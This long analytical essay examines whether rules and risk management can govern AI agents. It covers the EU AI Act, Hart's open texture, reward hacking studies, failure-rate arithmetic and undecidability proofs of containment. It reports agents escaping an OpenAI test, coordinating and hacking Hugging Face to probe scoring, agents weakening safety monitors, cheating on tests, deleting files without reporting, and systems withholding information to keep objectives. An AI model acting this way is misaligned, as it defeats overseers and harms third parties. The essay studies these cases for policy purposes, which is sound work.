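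The provider partly determines which uses it has to consider, because under Article 3(12) it sets the system's intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use, through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, should probably expect some managers to use it to decide whom to dismiss.

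Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on such things as public health, security and fundamental rights. Because actual effects count, a harm that nobody foresaw can still be a systemic risk once it has happened.

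"Reasonably foreseeable" is a weaker standard than prediction. It covers what a competent party could be expected to anticipate, but the Act does not specify how hard that party has to look. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, proposes an answer when analysing Article 9, which will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks once the postponed duties begin. He calls a risk known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen, and foreseeable if the harm has not happened but someone can already identify it. He would also count a risk as known, even if the provider is unaware of it, when the provider could discover it with reasonable effort, for example in a public database of AI incidents.

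Schuett also thinks that the more harm a risk could do, the more effort providers should put into foreseeing it. A provider should find it extremely difficult to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. This seems sensible, though it would require the most foresight about the risks with the fewest past cases to learn from.

Schuett worked from drafts of the Act, but the adopted Article 9 has the same main steps. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks, estimates them for the intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse, adds any discovered since the system went on sale, and takes measures against them. For a language model that produces abusive text, the provider might first train the model further, then add a filter, and finally warn users about what the filter misses. The provider then assesses the remaining risk and starts again if it is still too high. Schuett considers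 two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before release. He concludes that a provider must stop if it can't bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

An acceptable level of risk need not be zero. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann compares the standard to a principle from safety engineering, under which a company reduces a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

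Schuett says that the limit to intended uses and foreseeable misuses makes providers responsible only for "risks they can control". This treats foreseeable risks as controllable. But a company that publishes a model's weights may foresee that someone will remove the safeguards and be unable to prevent it. In 2022 the French presidency of the Council, which represents the EU's governments, proposed to limit Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and the Act as adopted contains this limit. The drafters thus recognised that a provider may foresee risks it cannot control, but they left those risks outside the article. Critics could fairly object that these are the risks that most need managing.

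### Steps that no provider foresaw

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) call the Act's reliance on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse its "foundational flaw". They argue that an agent finds paths to its goal that nobody programmed, so all its intermediate actions are "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer".

The Act requires a provider to foresee risks, not the exact actions a system will take, so this objection does not apply to it. A provider may foresee that an agent with access to a customer database could delete records, even if it does not foresee the command the agent would use. An action can also be foreseeable when the system has a random element. A developer who has seen an agent choose one of the same four actions in every trial can reasonably expect it to choose one of them next time.

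Discussing British guidance on agents, Osmond and Jego maintain that an agent is strictly bound by its instructions and by the tools its developer gives it. If an agent reads more personal data than it needs, they blame the developer for not restricting its access. On this view, a developer could foresee much of what an agent might do from a list of its permissions. But permissions restrict an agent only if the software that enforces them has no gaps, and an agent that is good at finding gaps may do more than the list allows.

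Their objection is stronger when several companies build an agent together. One company might publish a model, and another might put it in a loop and connect it to a live database. The first company never saw the combination, and Osmond and Jego think the Act gives no clear way to divide liability for what the agent does. The Act's definitions help a little, because anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name is a provider. The second company may therefore have to assess the risks of the finished agent, even though it knows less about the model than the first company does.

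### Harms that resist numbers

The Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, and it is not obvious how to measure its severity. Gasiola and colleagues give several reasons. A person whose data leaked may have no visible injury, only a fear of what somebody might do with the data. The same loss can matter much more to one person than to another. A widely used system may also affect so many people that nobody can trace all the consequences.

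If severity were a number, a provider could multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. Severity is hard to measure in money, which would be the obvious unit. The European Commission has stated that it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights, although an EU court once ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad.

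Even with a good unit, expected cost can hide how severe the harm could be. A one-in-ten chance of €1,000 of damage and a one-in-ten-million chance of €1 billion both have an expected cost of €100, but few regulators would treat them alike. Gasiola and colleagues therefore interpret the Act as putting severity first. Lawmakers chose the high-risk uses mainly because the harm could be serious, and a provider may show that its own system poses no significant risk.

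Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms to rights by severity, as judges do when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. A ranking is enough to compare two equally likely harms, but it can't settle whether a small chance of a grave violation is worse than a large chance of a minor one. The Act's definition of risk requires combining likelihood and severity, so somebody has to judge how to weigh them. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold for how much bias or intrusion is acceptable.

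This weakens the Act as a tool of measurement, but it is not evidence that AI is uncontrollable, because judges have the same difficulty in cases without AI, such as when they weigh a newspaper's freedom against a politician's privacy.

### Correcting the first estimate

Defenders of the Act can reply that the provider's first estimate does not have to be right. Article 3(25) defines a monitoring system through which providers collect experience from systems they have sold, to find out whether they need to correct anything immediately. Under Article 9, the results go into the next round of risk assessment. Schuett observes that this assessment covers even unforeseeable misuse once the provider has data showing that it happens.

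Monitoring a system in use can greatly improve an estimate of its failure rate. A developer who has run 10,000 tests without a failure knows only that the rate is probably below 300 in a million. If the first million uses then produce 50 failures, the 95% range narrows to between about 37 and 66 in a million. Because these are real uses, the developer also no longer has to guess what users will do.

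However, the improvement comes only after users have suffered those 50 failures. That may be acceptable for a wrong flight date but not for a failure that could kill thousands of people. The provider also has to notice the failures, and an applicant rejected by a biased system may never find out why. Finally, this kind of monitoring starts when a system goes on sale, but some harm happens earlier.

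### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, based on the investigators' six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

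OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep each one isolated. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones assigned these. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main purpose was apparently to find out how the exercises were scored, not to steal the answers.

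The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended method. They attacked another company to get round this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not built. Someone who knew the agents' goal and the real scoring rules might therefore have predicted that they would simply hand in the answers. She could have predicted the attack from their goal only if she also knew about their mistake.

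The agents also cooperated in ways that a test of one agent could not have revealed. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had worked on tasks it had assigned, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents also joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

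Suppose that OpenAI had first tested 10,000 agents one at a time, and that none had attacked anybody. The 3/n upper bound on the share of attackers would have been three in 10,000, or about nine among 30,000 agents. About 700 actually took part, because the agents were no longer independent and what one discovered could reach hundreds of others.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text of the investigation, although Wijk and colleagues state where they thought an omission was important. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long records of what the agents under investigation did. Even with those agents' written reasoning, they could explain only part of what had happened, and they still do not know why many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

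### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under state law against public nuisances and unfair business practices. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", and a few lines later he states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

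Bonta's two statements are compatible. A driver whose brakes sometimes fail can foresee a crash because the brakes are unpredictable, even though she cannot predict on which bend they will fail. Nobody could have predicted the 70,000 messages or which agent would give out the work, but OpenAI only had to foresee that agents with strong hacking skills might get out of the test and attack someone.

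The California Attorney General gives several reasons to think the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI had warned about cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade. It knew that its models sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task, and it left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with the models. Most importantly, he alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. If he can prove this, the risk was known in Schuett's sense as well as foreseeable, because harm of the same kind had already happened. Wijk and colleagues also mention "precursor activity" before the attack. No court has ruled on the Attorney General's allegations.

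"Entirely" is probably too strong. OpenAI could foresee an escape more easily than an organised attack by 700 agents, and the difference matters for deciding which precautions were reasonable. A company that expects one agent to misbehave might watch each agent separately and overlook what they do together. But European lawmakers had allowed for the possibility of cooperation two years earlier, when they included interaction with "other AI systems" in their definition of foreseeable misuse.

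The European standard probably did not apply to the agents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and at least one of the models involved was internal. Article 9 covers only high-risk systems, and the monitoring duty covers systems that a provider has already sold. If the same agents had escaped from a product on sale in the EU, the provider would have found it much harder to argue that no competent company could have anticipated the escape.

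Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company with that record can hardly call the next loss of control unforeseeable. But Bonta does not say how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each case was, and some of the cases may have happened after July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether 80 is many or few for the amount of testing it did.

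OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the safeguards the company had strengthened since July. If the labs had identified the challenge before the attack, this supports Bonta's claim that OpenAI could foresee it. Pusateri's defence would be stronger if he argued that no lab yet knows how to prevent such behaviour reliably. Even then, OpenAI could have postponed the test until it had a safer place to run it.

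## Whether rules can govern systems that act at large scale

A company that can't foresee what its agents will do might still give them rules, and a legislator might give the company rules. A rule is a general instruction, stated in advance, that others later apply to cases its author never saw. Unlike the order "Take that dog off the beach," the rule "No dogs on the beach" applies to any dog, so whoever wrote it did not have to predict which dogs would come.

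Critics doubt that this works for AI. Whoever writes a rule still has to foresee roughly what kinds of cases will arise, and agents that choose how to reach their goals may create new kinds. Agents that act millions of times a day will also break a rule fairly often, even if they almost always follow it.

### Rules for companies and rules for models

Most AI laws address companies. Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, requires a provider to manage the risks of its system. Developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by source. A model should put OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the instructions of a business that builds on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make biological weapons,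 but Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and leaves the model to use judgement.

A company's staff can read a law, ask a lawyer about it and worry about a fine, but a model follows its developer's rules only as far as training has adjusted its weights to make it do so. As with any training target, the network may learn something else. A legislature could therefore require every developer to publish rules for its models, and every developer could comply, even if no model behaved as its rules describe.

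Critics who say that rules cannot govern AI may mean that companies will break the law or that models will disobey the companies. A law can still work when models sometimes disobey, as long as it specifies what companies must do when that happens.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why even a simple rule cannot settle every case. In a 1958 essay, and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of clear cases, but no drafter can eliminate all the doubtful ones. Hart called this feature of rules open texture.

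Hart gave two reasons: lawmakers do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, and they therefore have not settled what they want in the cases they did not imagine. A council that bans cars for the sake of peace and quiet has not decided whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in a toy car, since the question never came up. The official who first meets the toy car has to make that choice and can't deduce it from the rule.

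Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in the same year that the core is open to doubt too. Suppose some veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the council probably didn't mean to exclude it. On Fuller's view, people can't apply even the clear part of a rule without asking what the rule is for. The same difficulty arises when a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop.

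Hart did not think open texture made law unworkable, because courts settle doubtful cases as they arise. A park keeper has time to wait for a ruling, but an AI agent usually has to decide in seconds, and thousands of copies may make the same decision before any person looks. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents on routine coding jobs had weakened its safety monitoring, but it did not know whether the agents had read their instructions too broadly or were evading the monitors.

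### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists know a similar problem from contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each party owes the other in every possible state of the world, but no real contract does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this ideal with a perfect reward function, which does not exist in practice either. A reward function is the formula that scores a system's actions in reinforcement learning.

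Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such gaps. The parties fail to think of something, decide that thinking of everything would take too much effort, or leave out terms that a court could not check.

AI designers leave gaps for much the same reasons as people who write contracts. They leave out goals that no known learning method can turn into a reward, just as contracts leave out terms that no court can check. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors of this kind are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

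Some gaps are deliberate. Parties to a contract who expect to know more later may leave a term open and renegotiate it, and a designer may similarly release a system and improve its reward function afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an advanced system that predicted a rewrite might withhold information to keep its present objective, much as a contracting party may keep quiet about a gap that benefits it.

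Incomplete contracts mostly work, because law and custom fill the gaps. Few people would expect a farmer to deliver peas that a hurricane has destroyed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed building AI that could also draw on law and custom. The boat-racing system in their example had no information about customs. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and they can usually explain what a reasonable buyer of peas would have meant. Lack of such information is now probably a smaller part of the problem than it was in 2018.

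### Agents that break rules they understand

An agent that knows what its user meant may still do something else. Reward hacking means passing the check on a task without doing the task as intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which four older models faced an impossible sorting task. They often cheated to pass the tests, even when explicitly told not to, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

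These agents had no doubt about what the rule covered, and a better-drafted rule would not have helped. Other cases are less clear. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat a shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, fewer than half of the models called their rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them.

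Developers can also remove the shortcut instead of forbidding it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the models worse at the tasks. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. Removing a shortcut doesn't depend on the model obeying a rule, but developers have to know that the shortcut exists.

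Enforcing a rule requires noticing when an agent breaks it. Efroni (2026) observes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people usually rely on human inspection or another language model to detect cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can reliably record which agents take them. This method detects only the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

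### What scale does to a small failure rate

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

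A rate of 0.8% sounds low, and for a single run it is. If an agent cheats with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case of cheating in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.008 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. With 1,000 runs it is more than 99.9%.

The measurements are rough. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. But even at a rate of 1.2%, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is 70%. A company that runs many agents can therefore expect some of them to cheat whichever of the tested models it picks, and nobody could comply with a law that prohibited all cheating.

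A law could instead limit the rate of cheating, which becomes more predictable as the number of runs grows. A million independent runs at 0.8% would produce about 8,000 cases of cheating, and 95% of the time the total would be within about 175 of that number. Nobody could predict which runs would go wrong, but the company could plan for the total and a regulator could check it. If the company could also correct the failures, this would be reliable control, though not full control. The rate can also come down, since Claude Opus 5, an earlier model than Opus 5.5, cheated in 14.1% of runs.

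### Copies that fail together

That calculation depends on independence, but copies of one model are not independent because they have the same weights. An input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

In the extreme case, 100 copies do the same job and either all cheat or none do. The chance of at least one case of cheating then falls from 55% to 0.8%, but the chance that ten or more copies cheat rises from about one in 100 million to 0.8%. The average number of cheating copies stays the same, but frequent small failures are replaced by rare large ones, which are harder to plan for and may be much harder to repair. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they work on different inputs and their outputs contain some randomness.

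Agents that can see each other's work also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

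Vaid also changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with nothing to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

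Agents that know they need only pass the visible tests have an unusually strong reason to cheat, so these percentages are probably higher than most companies would see. The experiments with labels matter more for rules. Governments publicise punishments because they expect other people to take them as a warning, but a record of a rejected cheat seems to have worked partly as instructions for these agents. A company that catches an agent cheating might do better to delete the cheat from the shared record than to mark it as forbidden.

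### Test rates and ordinary use

Gray Swan's figures do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because its researchers wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat, not to match the mix of jobs that customers have. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see a rate of 20%, and a company with different work might see no cheating.

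The real rate could be lower than the measured one, because most office tasks probably offer less temptation to cheat than a test of cheating does. It could also be higher, because some models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while a model can still find an honest solution. OpenAI's agents in July fit this pattern, since most of those that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible exercises. If users give agents harder work as the agents improve, a low rate on today's tests may not last.

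Reports from ordinary use have a different defect, in that they do not show how often failures occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking, but that is a share of complaints rather than of all runs, and few people post about runs in which nothing went wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, but it does not count the cases in which they did not.

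The missing number is the total number of runs. Companies that run agents on their own computers could count them, and a legislator could require these companies to report the total along with the failures. They could comply even if they could not prevent any failures.

### The argument from complexity

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give a more general account of why systems that act at large scale are hard to govern with rules. A complex system, such as an ant colony or a financial market, has many parts whose interactions produce behaviour that is hard to infer from the parts. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems, and the settings in which people use them, increasingly have several properties of complex systems.

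| Property | An example from Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear growth | The computing used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. |
| Emergence | GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, unlike smaller models of similar design. |
| Feedback loops | Predicted house prices influence real prices, which influence the next predictions. |
| Cascades | A minor defect in one model can spread to the many products that companies build on it. |
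| Tail risks | A faulty system at a wastewater plant could harm public health and marine life as well as the plant. |

Cascades through shared models follow from how companies build their products, but the evidence for emergence is more open to dispute, because a capability that seems to appear suddenly may have improved steadily. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task jumps from 11% to 60%. A regulator would need to measure accuracy on each step, not just success on finished tasks, to see the jump coming.

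Kolt and colleagues argue that AI regulators should be able to act early and at scale, keep adapting their rules, and set thresholds for action that do not depend on complete evidence.

The case for acting early comes from epidemics, where a lockdown does most good when few people are ill, which is also when the evidence for it is weakest. Kolt and colleagues argue that delay often multiplies a harm that spreads, whereas the burden of precautions tends to grow steadily. If a harm doubled every day, a ten-day delay would make it about a thousand times larger, while ten days of precautions would be only ten times as burdensome as one. A regulator might therefore tighten a safety standard after interim test results, without waiting for the final ones.

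But a regulator who acts on weak evidence will also restrict many systems that would have done no harm, and most faults in AI systems do not double every day. Kolt and colleagues partly allow for this. They base the decision largely on how closely a system is connected to others, and they expect less severe risks from systems that work in closed environments.

On one view, checking systems by hand may be ineffective at large scale, and automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. Ashby's law predicts that a small team of supervisors will have too few different responses to control such systems, and automation would ease that shortage. However, an automated monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches may share their blind spots.

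Kolt and colleagues consider detailed rules that try to anticipate every contingency "inherently limited" and see advantages in open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion. For instance, the EU can amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act does not specify what evidence would justify a change. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect. But rules that are easy to revise are also easy to remove. Their examples include the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

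They also argue that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk largely ignores risks that cascade unpredictably, because it refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. This criticism is only partly right, since the definition also covers actual effects and is limited to risks that can spread.

Critics who think AI is uncontrollable could take their premise about prediction from complexity theory. Kolt and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise, that governments should intervene sooner and on less evidence.

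### Lawmakers as sorcerer's apprentices

Lawmakers who adapt the rules risk starting a process of regulation that they cannot keep up with. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, compares them to the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, who enchants a broom to carry water and then can't make it stop. The paper applies the story to AI developers first.

Pagallo gives two precedents from EU law. A 2000 directive on electronic money became obsolete soon after it took effect, because companies such as PayPal had introduced new forms of payment, and lawmakers replaced it in 2009. A 2008 regulation left much of the supervision of drones to national authorities. The rules became fragmented, and lawmakers had to introduce common ones in 2018.

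One defence is to write laws that do not depend on a particular technology. The European Commission tried to do this in its 2021 draft of the AI Act with a single "future-proof" definition of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added separate definitions for general-purpose models, general-purpose systems, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, along with a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. Pagallo calls the result "a legal monster" and thinks frequent revision is probably inevitable.

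Clarke (2026), in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, shows how trying to cover everything can burden the people who must comply. The Act has about 90,000 words, and official guidance on only its earliest provisions added another 60,000. Further guidelines came out 18 days before the duties they explained took effect. Clarke, a consultant and not a lawyer, scores the Act against 16 criteria for effective regulation and finds that all its schemes fall short, though he acknowledges the weights and scores are subjective.

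Pagallo correctly predicted that the Act would be revised early. The Digital Omnibus amended it less than two years after the Act entered into force. His explanation fits less well, because the EU did not cite new technology as its reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The ban on systems that make sexual images without consent is closer to what he described, since lawmakers added it after image generators became widely available.

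A gap of nine or ten years between versions of a law, as with electronic money and drones, is not unusually short. These precedents are worrying because AI is changing so quickly. If the recent doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of task that agents can finish would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A law that refers to a system's abilities could go out of date in that time, but a duty to report deaths or pay for damage would not.

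### Aviation and finance

Defenders of regulation can reply that governments already regulate large, fast and partly unpredictable activities. Aviation authorities, for example, certify designs, license pilots, require airlines to report incidents and order changes after accidents, all without predicting each flight. Aviation also has a version of the problem of identical copies, since aircraft of one type share a design. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the whole type.

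The comparison with aviation fails over how regulators know that a design is safe. American and European authorities require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. By the usual statistical bound, showing this through flying alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and from physics they understand. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a trained model fails, so they rely much more on tests. Aviation authorities also know where every airliner is registered, whereas nobody has a list of all the copies of a model whose weights are public.

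Financial regulators rely less on understanding what causes a problem. When the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% in a day, US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes. The rule works whether the cause is a war, a rumour or a faulty program, so nobody has to foresee it. A similar rule could suspend a company's AI agents when an unusual number of them trigger an alarm.

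But share prices give exchanges a simple number to watch, and all the trades they need to halt pass through a few organisations. No single number measures the harm done by agents that send emails, edit files and use websites. A developer that runs all its agents on its own computers is somewhat like an exchange, but it cannot halt copies that run elsewhere. Even in finance, such rules can miss a fast failure at one firm. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour while the market as a whole stayed open.

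### Rules that need less foresight

Lawmakers who can't list the dangers in advance can still set a standard, such as Hart's example of a duty to take reasonable care. A court decides afterwards what care was reasonable, when it knows facts that the legislator did not. The weakness is that a company that misjudges what is reasonable may repeat the mistake in every copy of its agent for years before a court rules, whereas a driver who misjudges it causes one accident. Anthropic's preference for judgement over detailed rules has a related weakness, because the judgement comes from the training whose results are in question.

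A licensing regulator only has to assess the evidence that an applicant submits. For agents, much of that evidence would come from tests, whose results may not carry over to harder tasks. Osmond and Jego similarly object that the tests in the US government's voluntary risk framework suit a fixed output that people can compare with a known answer, and cannot validate an agent that invents its own sequence of steps. In their view, regulators should look at the instructions, permissions, isolation and surrounding code that a developer gives an agent.

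Rules that limit an AI agent's permissions are promising because an inspector can check those permissions without predicting how the agent will use them. However, an agent that is good at hacking may get around the limits.

Liability requires the least foresight from lawmakers, since they need only decide who pays. It works particularly well for small, independent failures. A company that expects about 8,000 minor failures in a million runs can set money aside for them, and an insurer can price the risk. An insurer can cover thousands of houses against fire because they rarely burn at the same time. But if one flaw makes every copy of an agent fail at once, all the claims arrive together, and the total may exceed what the company and its insurer can pay.

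Rules that can be revised work for dangers that develop slowly enough for lawmakers to respond. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, which is fast for EU legislation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few days to organise. No legislature could have changed a rule in that time, so any correction had to come from the people running the agents.

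## Proofs that full control is impossible, and what they leave open

Several papers use theorems from mathematical logic to argue that no check can perfectly determine beforehand whether an AI agent is harmless, and some conclude that nobody can fully control advanced AI. The classical theorems are correct, but whether that conclusion follows depends on what "control" means and on how closely an AI system resembles the programs in the proofs.

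### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, or "halt", and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, but one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches 0 runs forever. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests one even number after another and opens a safe only if it finds an exception. Proving that this program will never open the safe would prove the conjecture.

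The halting problem is to find a single method that, given any program and its input, correctly determines in a finite time whether the program will halt. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such method exists.

Suppose a program called Halts always correctly predicts whether a program will eventually stop. A programmer can then write a second program, Contrary, which runs Halts on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Halts predicts. If Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Halts predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot always be right. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Halts to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails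 for an author who looks up her own entry and does the opposite.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never stop.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that this is true of every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever print the letter X. If we add a final instruction to print X to a program that prints nothing, the new program prints X exactly when the original halts. An algorithm that could always detect whether a program prints X would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such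 as whether it is longer than 1,000 lines.

### A perfect harm detector

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give essentially the same proof with harm to people in place of the letter X:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
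3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone, and then carries out an act that harms people.
4. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful act. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from harm to containment by adding a definition and an assumption. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. A strategy that met the definition would have to judge every program correctly, so they conclude that no such strategy exists.

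The definition is demanding. A guard who locks up every machine prevents all the harm they might do, but this does not count as containment because he also locks up the harmless ones.

The proof is also about predicting harm, not preventing it. Nobody can always tell whether HaltHarm will reach its last instruction, but an engineer could delete that instruction or cut the power when the program got to it. Preventing harm is harder with a real agent, because its code has no single harmful instruction to delete, and the same email may be harmless or ruinous depending on who reads it.

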